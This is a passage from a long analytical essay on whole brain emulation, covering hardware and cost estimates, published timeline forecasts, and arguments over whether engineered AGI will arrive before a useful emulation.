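An emulation with frozen synapses might still do a lot for a few minutes. It would have whatever knowledge and skills the scan preserved, and it could keep a thought in mind through continuing neural activity. Another commenter on Dalrymple's discussion pointed out that people who have never imagined an upside-down purple tree can answer questions about one by combining things they already know. A third guessed that an emulation of a mathematics olympiad champion, scanned just before the exam, could do well in it without being able to form lasting memories.

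The discussion compares such an emulation with H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. H.M. could still improve at some physical skills with practice, which a frozen emulation could not do, so the comparison makes the emulation seem a little more capable than it would be. The emulation might understand each page of an unfamiliar report but forget the first by the time it reached the last. Written notes would help only if they were short enough to reread every time.

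That rules out most research. The commenter with the purple tree argued that a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a lot of string theory but could not write groundbreaking new papers, because that takes weeks or months of building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. He thought GPT-4 could already do much of what a frozen emulation could, and AI systems have improved greatly since 2023. Salamon's four thousand years of working time would be of little use if the researchers had to start again every few minutes.

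Dalrymple said that an upload made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn. According to him, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this would make uploads useless for reducing existential risk. Dalrymple was less sure, because emulations that cannot learn might be enough if hard problems can be split into small pieces that separate workers solve without remembering the rest, an idea called factored cognition. But he was very uncertain whether they can, and he doubted that even uploads able to learn would save the world, which was part of why he had stopped pursuing the technology.

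A forecast that leaves out learning therefore gives too early a date for a useful emulation. Nobody has a good basis for estimating how many years too early, because nobody has yet tried to work out the full update rules for even one type of neuron.

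## Computers needed to run an emulation

Even with a perfect scan and a full set of rules, an emulation needs a computer to run on, and the size of that computer depends on how much biology the model includes. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, the 2008 Oxford report's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, because nobody knew how much detail a faithful emulation needs. This is still unknown, so the best one can do is pick a plausible model and estimate the computing power it would need.

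### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues choose two models. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which take 4 to 40 operations per millisecond each, and synapses that produce the same brief pulse after every spike. The more complex one divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, at about 3,450 operations per millisecond, and its synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds. Both models leave out long-term learning, glia, and the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits.

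The more complex model needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second to run as fast as a living brain, and synapses account for 98% of that. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and updating one synapse takes about eight operations per step, or 80,000 a second. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. The 86 billion neurons add only 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Simplifying the neurons therefore reduces the total very little, which is why Schons arrives at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second for a human brain made of the simplest neurons available.

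The usual unit for computers of this size is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a human emulation with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. But an H100 reaches its theoretical speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. Spikes are rare and involve data scattered across memory, so the relevant speed is about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second per chip, and the emulation would need 209,000 chips.

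Moving the data would be even harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to move 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 can read about three terabytes a second from its own memory, so the emulation would need nine million H100s.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of that work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in nearly every step nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a formula to work out how far the synapse has recovered since the last one. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second, a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

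The saving for the whole brain is smaller because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need updating at every step. Delivering spikes between chips also adds overhead. A realistic overall saving is perhaps 10- to 50-fold.

Simulating learning brings the total back up. Rules that act only when spikes arrive would add little, but a rule that tracks the calcium level in every synapse might double the work, to about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second before any savings. The doubling is a placeholder because nobody knows the real update rules. Storing numbers at half the usual precision lets each chip work about twice as fast, which is equivalent to halving the work. Together, these adjustments reduce the requirement to between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and a little over 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

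| Human brain at normal speed | Operations a second | H100s for the arithmetic | Synapse data | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complex model, no lasting learning | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 209,000 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| With learning | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 450,000 | 5 petabytes | 60,000 |
| Also event-driven, at half precision | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 4,500 to 22,000 | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |

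### Why memory sets the number of chips

An event-driven simulation can skip computation for inactive synapses, but it must still store their state. Simulating learning roughly doubles the memory needed, from 16 to 32 bytes per synapse, because each synapse's recent history must also be stored. The total is about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 at half precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips, at least twice as many as the arithmetic requires.

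Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 chips are common, but the lower part of that range depends on deleting synapses. Most synapses are weak, and deleting the weakest 50% to 90% might shrink the data to one or two petabytes. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Deletion also seems riskier for an emulation of a specific person, since some of the deleted synapses might hold memories. With moderate deletion, 20,000 chips is a reasonable central figure.

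The evidence for lower precision is better. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight* (2021) reports that the main features of a model network's activity survive when its synaptic strengths are stored coarsely. Learning may need more precision, because rounding can erase a small change before the next one adds to it. If the learning records had to stay at full precision, the data would take up about 4.5 petabytes and need 56,000 chips.

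Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, and 20 for a mouse brain, but he assumes much simpler neurons. His human figure matches the other estimate partly by luck. About 20,000 chips can hold the 1 to 3 petabytes his human model needs, but to perform 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, each chip would have to run at seven times an H100's ordinary speed. He expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data anyway.

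The largest simulation so far suggests that he is right about that. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a run with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run used 18,432 of the machine's nodes, and the model wouldn't fit on fewer than 4,608. It sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. If an emulation used its chips that inefficiently, the limit would be arithmetic rather than memory, and 20,000 chips would be far too few.

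Feng and colleagues also have a memory-saving method that an emulation couldn't use. The wiring in their model is random within limits set by MRI scans, so the computer can discard a neuron's connections and regenerate them from the same random seed whenever the neuron fires. In tests, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its original level. A scanned brain's connections can't be regenerated from a seed, so they have to be stored.

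### What an hour of thought would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, 10,000 cost $20,000, and 40,000 cost $80,000. With 20,000 chips, an hour of the emulation's thought costs $40,000 if it thinks at human speed and $8,000 if it thinks five times faster. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional, who charges around $200 an hour.

The cost comparison with AI is worse for emulation. AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment, and a 2,000-word memo comes to about 3,000 tokens. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs less than ten cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $24,000 to $120,000. The AI's cost may be higher, because it may generate many times more text while reasoning than it delivers, but even a thousandfold increase would leave the emulation hundreds of times more expensive.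 The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips a copy, or 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

These prices cover only running a finished emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for the computing needed to fit the model to data beforehand, because it varies too much between models.

### Why the speed limit is about five times human

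If the emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a computer running it at human speed has 100 microseconds to finish each step. At five times human speed it has 20 microseconds, and at ten times it has 10. If 20,000 chips share the work, each has 4.3 million neurons to update per step, which takes about 11 microseconds, not counting synapses. This design therefore cannot run at ten times human speed, while at five times it has about 9 microseconds per step left for synapses and everything else.

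Even five times human speed is optimistic. Reading and rewriting a synapse moves about 64 bytes, so at one spike a second, a full set of synapses produces 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second. Forty thousand H100s could in theory move 120 petabytes per second, but programs that access scattered memory locations typically reach only 10% to 30% of the maximum, which would allow one to three times human speed. Storing each neuron's outgoing connections side by side, as Feng and colleagues do, would help.

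Spreading the emulation over more chips would leave fewer neurons on each, at a higher price, but communication would become the obstacle. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) compared three common kinds of neuron model and found that network delays and memory bandwidth become severe bottlenecks for all of them as the number of neurons grows. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop between nodes, which is longer than the one microsecond a whole simulation step would last at a hundred times human speed.

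Spikes in a real brain take time to travel, so chips that simulate distant parts of it don't have to exchange messages at every step. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average delay is about 76 steps. But at the thousandfold speed in Salamon's example, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. At that speed, twenty thousand chips in a data centre would be hard to keep synchronized, however much was spent on them.

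At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would be worth twenty years of working time per emulation instead of four thousand.

Speed also affects how soon an emulation could be ready. Developers would want to run one for at least a month of brain time to see whether its learning rules drift. That takes six days at five times human speed, but ten years at 1/120 of human speed, the speed of the Fudan simulation.

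### Better chips

Chips that keep their memory beside each processor core can run simulations faster. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports running a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex on four Graphcore processors at 22.7 times biological speed, a record for that model. The model has about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. On eight processors, its top speed was 15.6 times biological speed.

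This kind of memory is fast but small. The model needed at least four processors to fit, so a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 2.3 million. Neuromorphic machines, whose circuits are designed for spikes, also have limited capacity. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, holds 128 billion synapses, so a human brain would need about 1,300 such machines. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that neuromorphic hardware often restricts the kinds of neuron and synapse it can represent.

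Ordinary chips will keep improving, but more slowly in memory bandwidth and communication between chips, which matter for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. If the cost of an hour of emulated thought fell as fast as memory bandwidth has risen, it would take about 16 years to drop from $8,000 to $200. Faster progress is possible, particularly if someone builds chips for emulation. But cheaper memory would also make AI cheaper, so emulations might come to cost no more than human workers and still cost far more than AI.

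### Compressing an emulation into a smaller network

Compression could lower the price much more. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's useful work, given the right software. That is several hundred times less than the least demanding version of the detailed model needs. About 15 H100s could supply it for $30 an hour, even at their ordinary speed.

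Carlsmith estimates how much computing power it takes to match the brain, but doesn't provide software that would do it. Developers could look for that software through distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one, in this case the emulation. This might take fairly little computing if they could train on one brain region at a time, using every spike as data. They would get far less information from each hour of running the emulation if they could train only on what it says and does.

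The next few seconds of behaviour are probably the easiest part to copy. It is much harder to copy how a person's beliefs and memories develop over a year, and developers might have to run the full emulation for a year of brain time to collect examples. That would cost $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed, which would take ten weeks. A rich project could afford the faster run, but one year of one life may be too little data.

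A distilled copy would also lose some of emulation's appeal. It would be closer to a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, so its values might differ from the original's in situations the training never covered. People have the same worry about engineered AI. And anyone who learned how to do the brain's work in 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would have learned something useful for building AGI directly.

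### Cheap enough to build, too expensive to compete

A lack of computers isn't holding emulation back. Colossus's 100,000 H100s could run about five emulations at the central estimate, if there were a model to run. Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. Feng and colleagues had a computer big enough for 100 trillion synapses, but they left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it across a whole brain.

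If emulations arrived only shortly before engineered AGI, though, their running cost would limit what they could do in that time. *AI 2027* forecasts that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2026. One per cent of that would run 20 emulations and cost $7 billion a year. Working around the clock at five times human speed, they would do as much as roughly 440 full-time researchers, who would cost under $200 million a year.

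A project might still pay for emulations if it needed one particular person's judgement, or twenty years of continuous thought within four, but not for general labour. If engineered AGI arrived a year later at anything like today's AI prices, most users would switch to it at once, and emulations would fail Cannell's test that they cost no more in total than AGI. Advocates of emulation-first would therefore need a lead of many years, or a pause that continued after the first emulation arrived and still left enough chips to run it.

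## Published dates and budgets for a human emulation

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from before 2040 to well into the next century. They differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. Some estimated only when a big enough computer would be affordable, one assumed unlimited money, and most left it unclear whether the emulation could learn.

### Dates based on the price of computing

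Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report gives several dates. For each level of detail, they estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain and when $1 million would buy it, extrapolating from two trends. Processing per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
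|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network (level four) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical detail (level five) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| Small molecules (level six) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 |

A budget of $1 billion would make the dates 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 on the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical detail is enough.

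The faster trend has not held. At $2 an hour, $1 million now rents about 57 H100s for a year, which together perform about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That is about 260 times less than the faster trend predicted for 2019. The slower trend has been much more accurate. If prices fall at that rate from now on, $1 million will buy 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in about 2042, the date in the 2008 table. But these dates are only for the computer, so an emulation could arrive much later.

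Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the calculation. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and records how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, and each run went as follows:

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on level five. This sets the computing power needed, C.
2. Draw a budget for computing, B, between $1 million and $1 billion.
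3. Draw a curve, M(t), for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of past prices, so progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B is at least C.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. Draw the time from then until scanning succeeds, from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of ten years.
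6. Draw the time from the same starting year until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. This has a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

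These dates exclude the 20% of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If those runs count as failures, the chance of emulation doesn't reach 50% until about 2072. With an older set of computer prices, the median among successful runs was 2059, but 51% of runs failed, so the overall chance never reached 50%.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulated workers, objected to these failures in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He found it very implausible that computing would soon permanently stop getting cheaper, or that an emulation project's budget would never grow. Sandberg also tried a version with no limit on progress, and the median moved to 2115. A plain exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend in computer prices and misses the faster progress after 2000. The choice of curve alone can move the median by about 50 years.

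Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement met than it is in Sandberg's model. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second for level five, but the more complex model that Zanichelli and colleagues use needs about 10<sup>19</sup>. Cheaper hardware would bring Sandberg's dates forward, but they would then depend mostly on how long the neuroscience takes, which he calls the hardest part to estimate. He describes the model's inputs as his own guesses. He also warns that if the neuroscience is finished last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and computers might by then be able to run many emulations at once.

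### Before 2040, with unlimited money

In 2023, Dalrymple gave a much earlier date. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he said he had for the first time seen a concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The discussion puts the cost at about $500 billion over 15 years.

Dalrymple estimated that the microscopes needed to scan a human brain would cost $120 billion, not including research or operations. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded elevenfold in each direction, would fill 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope scanning 10,000 cubic micrometres a second would take about six million years, so a ten-year project would need 600,000 microscopes, at $200,000 each. He estimated only $3 billion for 300 synchrotron beamlines, but that assumes scanning becomes ten times faster and that a neuron's shape reveals enough about its receptors.

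The $120 billion estimate now looks too high. LICONN has since imaged brain tissue more than five times as fast as Dalrymple assumed, so a ten-year scan of a brain the size he used would need about 110,000 microscopes. They would cost $33 billion at $300,000 each.

Cheaper scanning doesn't make his date much more likely, because he thought membrane proteins were the more probable obstacle. He has also said that the resulting uploads might be unable to form new memories. He therefore claims only that a huge effort might produce a personal emulation before 2040, not that a useful one will probably exist by then.

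### Tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He thinks a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons calls these figures optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten more years and the human one 20 to 50 more. A human emulation could therefore arrive at any time from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. His estimates for small animals draw on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives three to eight years for the fish and the fly,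 but it quotes Arkhipov, who worked on the same report as Schons, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent estimates.

Schons forecasts a generic emulation built from many brains, but it is less clear whether he expects it to learn. His essay includes lasting changes in wiring among the necessary components, and in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* he requires neurons to form and remove connections. However, the computing estimates in his team's report leave out long-term learning. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, interprets his forecast as describing a brain whose synapses do not change. If that is right, a useful emulation would come later than the late 2040s.

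The mouse emulation is a doubtful step in the forecast. In his guide, Schons writes that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore depend on inferring how most neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative.

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon Systems had promised to emulate a mouse brain within two years. This is a company's claim about its own product, and there is good reason to doubt it. The large US government programme aims to scan only about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would have to map the rest itself or guess most of the wiring.

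### Why the connectome seems to cost more than the emulation

Schons estimates that a complete human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. According to a footnote, part of the difference is that the connectome estimate uses today's prices for equipment and storage, while the emulation budget is for the 2040s. If the connectome took up half of a $30 billion budget, its cost would have to fall about sevenfold in twenty years, which seems possible.

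Schons's mouse figures are harder to reconcile with his human ones. A $1 billion mouse emulation would cost about $14 per neuron, and a $30 billion human emulation would cost about $0.35. The cost per neuron would have to fall fortyfold in perhaps 10 to 15 years. The fall could be smaller if some of the mouse budget is counted as paying for methods that the human project could reuse. Even so, from mouse to human, Schons multiplies the cost of the connectome by about 1,000 but the cost of the emulation by only a few tens. At today's prices, a human emulation would need a budget of at least $100 billion.

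Zanichelli and colleagues also offer an online calculator, the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, for estimating the cost of such projects. It is an interactive version of their team's cost and timeline model, so it can't be used to check Schons's figures independently.

Another way to check them is to add up the costs of the parts. The microscopes for a fast expansion scan would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and staff up to $300 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a year of cloud storage for the compressed images at about $2.4 billion. Measuring the update rules might cost $100 million to $10 billion, and running one emulation for a year at human speed about $350 million. The total is roughly $4 billion to $17 billion, not counting developing the new optics, rehearsing on mice, and proofreading. At the speed PATHFINDER allows, proofreading would add about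 $180 billion. So whether a human emulation costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars depends mainly on whether software can trace neurons with almost no human help.

### Forecasts that take AGI into account

In October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, gave a combined estimate of November 2073 for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). On another Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1.3% chance of being the first human-level digital intelligence.

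If both groups think alike, the 2073 date doesn't show how long emulation would take without AGI. Most of these forecasters expect human-level AI to come first, and it might then speed up emulation or leave nobody willing to pay for it. The 1.3% question, Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, requires an emulated human who is functioning, lasting and sane. It is void if neither technology exists by 2060, so the forecast is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI stalled for decades.

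*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation is decades away without AGI but would take about a year or more with it, because even very capable AI would have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to be processed. The memo allows three to 12 months for working out the update rules, two to four for testing on mice, and two to four for the human scan. Done one after another, these steps take seven to 20 months. Equipment for the fastest schedule would cost around $10 billion. The AI model Claude drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed costs, so those figures need checking.

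Metaculus forecasters seem to disagree with this schedule. They gave a 1% chance on a question by will_aldred (2024) about human mind uploading five years after AGI. This may be partly because the memo estimates how fast a determined project could go, while the Metaculus question is about what will happen, and people might have little reason to build expensive emulations once they had AGI. Still, a chance as low as 1% suggests that many forecasters also expect the technical work to take longer.

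According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson guesses that emulation will be available within a century, and as of 2024 he still believed it would arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI. This view is unusual, mainly because he expects engineered AGI to take much longer than most forecasters do. His emulation date isn't especially early.

Forecasters also expect the first emulation to be expensive to run. In June 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was about $5,300 for each hour of the emulation's experience. That is a little below the $8,000 to $40,000 it would cost on today's chips, but the estimate came from only 41 forecasters, with a range of $90 to $236,000.

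### Which disagreements are real

| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Money assumed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2033 to 2068 for level five | An affordable computer only | $1 million for computing | Price trends |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064, if ever; 2059 or 2115 with other price curves | One emulation at human speed | $1 million to $1 billion for computing | Random draws from his own estimates |
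| Dalrymple, 2023 | Possibly before 2040 | Personal, possibly unable to form new memories | Unlimited, about $500 billion | A technical plan and rough costs |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Generic, learning unclear | Tens of billions, or ten times more | Expert interviews and trends |
| Metaculus, 2025 | 2073 | A full human emulation | Whatever is spent | Pooled predictions |
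| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | About a year or more after AGI, otherwise decades away | An emulation that can learn | About $10 billion for the fastest schedule | Adding up the steps |
| Hanson | Within a century | Emulated workers | Not specified | Personal judgement |

Dalrymple and Schons disagree less than their dates suggest, because Dalrymple described what might be possible with unlimited money, whereas Schons assumed a much smaller budget and a series of successful animal projects. The 2008 dates can't be compared directly with either, since they leave out scanning and neuroscience.

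The main disagreement is about biology. Dalrymple's date requires researchers to find a way to label enough proteins within a few years, while Sandberg allows that neuroscientists may need many decades to turn a scan into a working model. More money for microscopes wouldn't settle this. Successful emulations of a fish or a fly would help, especially if they could learn, because they would show how much detail a scan has to capture.

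The late 2040s look early for a useful emulation built without AGI or a huge increase in funding. Sandberg's main estimate is in the 2060s, and even the shorter of Schons's two delays would move his date to the late 2060s. The 2060s or 2070s are therefore a more reasonable central guess, although nobody has published a forecast specifically for a generic emulation that can learn for months and do skilled work.

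## The case that engineered AI will arrive first

Most people who have compared the two technologies expect engineered AGI to arrive before a useful emulation. AI is improving quickly and attracts far more money than emulation research. Anyone who understood the brain well enough to simulate it could probably build an AGI with less effort. An emulation also has to match a real brain, whereas an engineered AI can use any design that works. These reasons are partly independent, so engineered AGI could still arrive first even if one of them turned out to be wrong.

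### Pace and money

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR bases on how long tasks take skilled people. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take people three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record 80% horizon on 20 April 2026 as 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

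One new model caused that jump, so it doesn't mean that horizons double every few weeks. The tasks are also all in software, where AI has improved most. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes much weaker results for AI agents that browse the web or shop on consumers' behalf.

Software matters more than other fields here because AI companies use it to build AI. Better coding agents speed up research, which produces better coding agents. In January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own figure for May was lower, at over 80% of merged code. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI that speeds up research might create a runaway loop.

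The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, tracks this loop with a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier. But in February, the project had judged that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and had moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Even at that slower pace, AGI would arrive well before the late 2040s, when Schons's optimistic forecast expects emulation.

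AI gets roughly ten thousand times as much money as brain emulation. Large technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions, according to the 2026 memo that forecasts emulation about a year after AGI. The ratio exaggerates AI's advantage, since much of the AI money pays for serving customers, and emulation researchers benefit from the chips and tracing software that come out of AI. Making the budgets comparable would still take an enormous change in priorities.

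Fast progress and heavy spending make early AGI likely but don't guarantee it. The companies might run into a problem that more chips can't solve. The other two arguments matter most in that case, because they would still apply.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how an AGI modelled on the brain might work, argues that emulation will lose the race even if today's AI methods stall. He doesn't expect large language models to reach AGI. His argument runs as follows:

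1. A brain contains too much detail for anyone to measure and simulate all of it.
2. To decide which details to leave out, researchers need to know what each part of the brain does and how.
3. Once they know this well enough to emulate a brain, they also know how its learning algorithms work.
4. Writing those algorithms into a new AI is easier than finishing the emulation, because the AI doesn't need the biological details or anyone's memories.
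5. Somebody will therefore probably build the AI first.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Byrnes supports with cases in which neurons do something that a reasonable model would leave out. For example, when a mother breastfeeds, certain neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. This pattern is easy to describe, but even knowing exactly what they were trying to explain, researchers took decades to reproduce it in a model built up from individual neurons. In the model that finally worked, published in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as input branches, and some of the signals bypass synapses.

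In another of his cases, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two chemical processes in the brain's taste area seem to explain this timing. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds could fail to make sense of their measurements of these cells.

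Byrnes also cites Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation" and cofounded Carboncopies. Koene said in an interview that he used to stress how little of the brain builders would need to understand, but had come to think that view a bit naive, because they have to check that they collected the right data and chose the right model. To check a model of the hippocampus, for instance, they need to know how a hippocampus should behave. He still thought they could copy a particular person without understanding everything about them.

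The opposing view goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that engineers could copy the brain's parts and let the mind emerge, and Hanson and Dalrymple seem to hold versions of it. Byrnes gives a good example in its favour. Someone who receives a program that factorises large numbers can run it without knowing how it works, and running it is much easier than decoding it. But he argues that this is possible only because we know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction. We know far less about how neurons respond and change.

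The disagreement depends partly on how many different things each approach would require researchers to study. Copying the brain looks attractive if a few kinds of neuron make up a huge variety of circuits, because the neurons would then be easier to characterise than the circuits. Byrnes doubts that the difference is so large. He reasons that the brain can't have more than perhaps a few thousand distinct working parts, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. The usual estimate of 100 to 1,000 types of neuron isn't much smaller, so copying might save less work than it seems.

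The fly models offer some evidence against Byrnes. Shiu and colleagues predicted which neurons trigger feeding without a theory of how the feeding circuit works, so copying worked here without much understanding. But they modeled a fast reflex and kept the synapses fixed. Most of Byrnes's examples concern changes that take minutes or hours, and nobody has made similar predictions for those. His argument is therefore strongest for an emulation that can learn.

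Machine learning might make it possible to emulate a brain without understanding how it works. With Kording and colleagues' proposed compiler, for example, nobody would have to work out what a synapse is for. A more radical proposal is to skip the scan and train a network on recordings of a person's brain activity and behaviour until it can predict what comes next. Byrnes objects that such a network couldn't recover a memory that the person never recalled during the recordings. He also thinks this route is unlikely to beat other AI. If deep learning can reach AGI, developers will train on the enormous supply of online video instead of scarce and expensive brain recordings. If it can't, brain recordings won't help.

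That objection applies to training on recordings but not to the compiler, which would use a scan and could preserve memories. The compiler has not been tested on the retina or on a whole fly, but if it succeeded on the first and then the second, there would be good reason to think that researchers could emulate larger brains without first discovering their algorithms.

Byrnes accepts that emulation could arrive at nearly the same time as engineered AGI if researchers already had a complete human connectome when they worked out the brain's algorithms, which is one reason he supports connectomics. But he sees reasons emulation could still take years longer. A person's memories are stored in a form that suits biological neurons and might not convert cleanly to one that suits chips. AI developers could use an artificial substitute for any part of the brain they didn't understand, but an emulation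 has to reproduce the original. And an adult mind has spent decades adapting to a particular body, so it might work badly without one. Even if emulation did come first, he would expect someone to build a brain-like AGI from the same knowledge within a couple of years.

### How much emulation research would help AI builders

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has also worked on AI risk, goes further than Byrnes and argues that trying to build an emulation would bring engineered AGI closer long before the emulation was finished. Some parts of the brain are much easier to record, scan and model than others, so researchers will go through many stages at which they can emulate only part of the brain. He calls the results partial brain emulations. One example would be an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over days, which AI developers could use to improve their learning algorithms.

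On this view, a project that stopped halfway would make engineered AGI arrive sooner, but not brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think secrecy would prevent this, because the work would need too many people for too long, and they would take methods and ideas with them when they left. He thinks leaving out the learning rules would be safer but would give up most of the benefit.

Companies are already seeking such knowledge. Benson-Tilsen points to Flourish, which has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists has said they want to collect data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

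The 2026 memo arrives at a very small number for the same effect. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, put at 3%, by the project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience, put at 7%. The second figure assumes that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on research into how brains compute. The result is 0.21% of a year:

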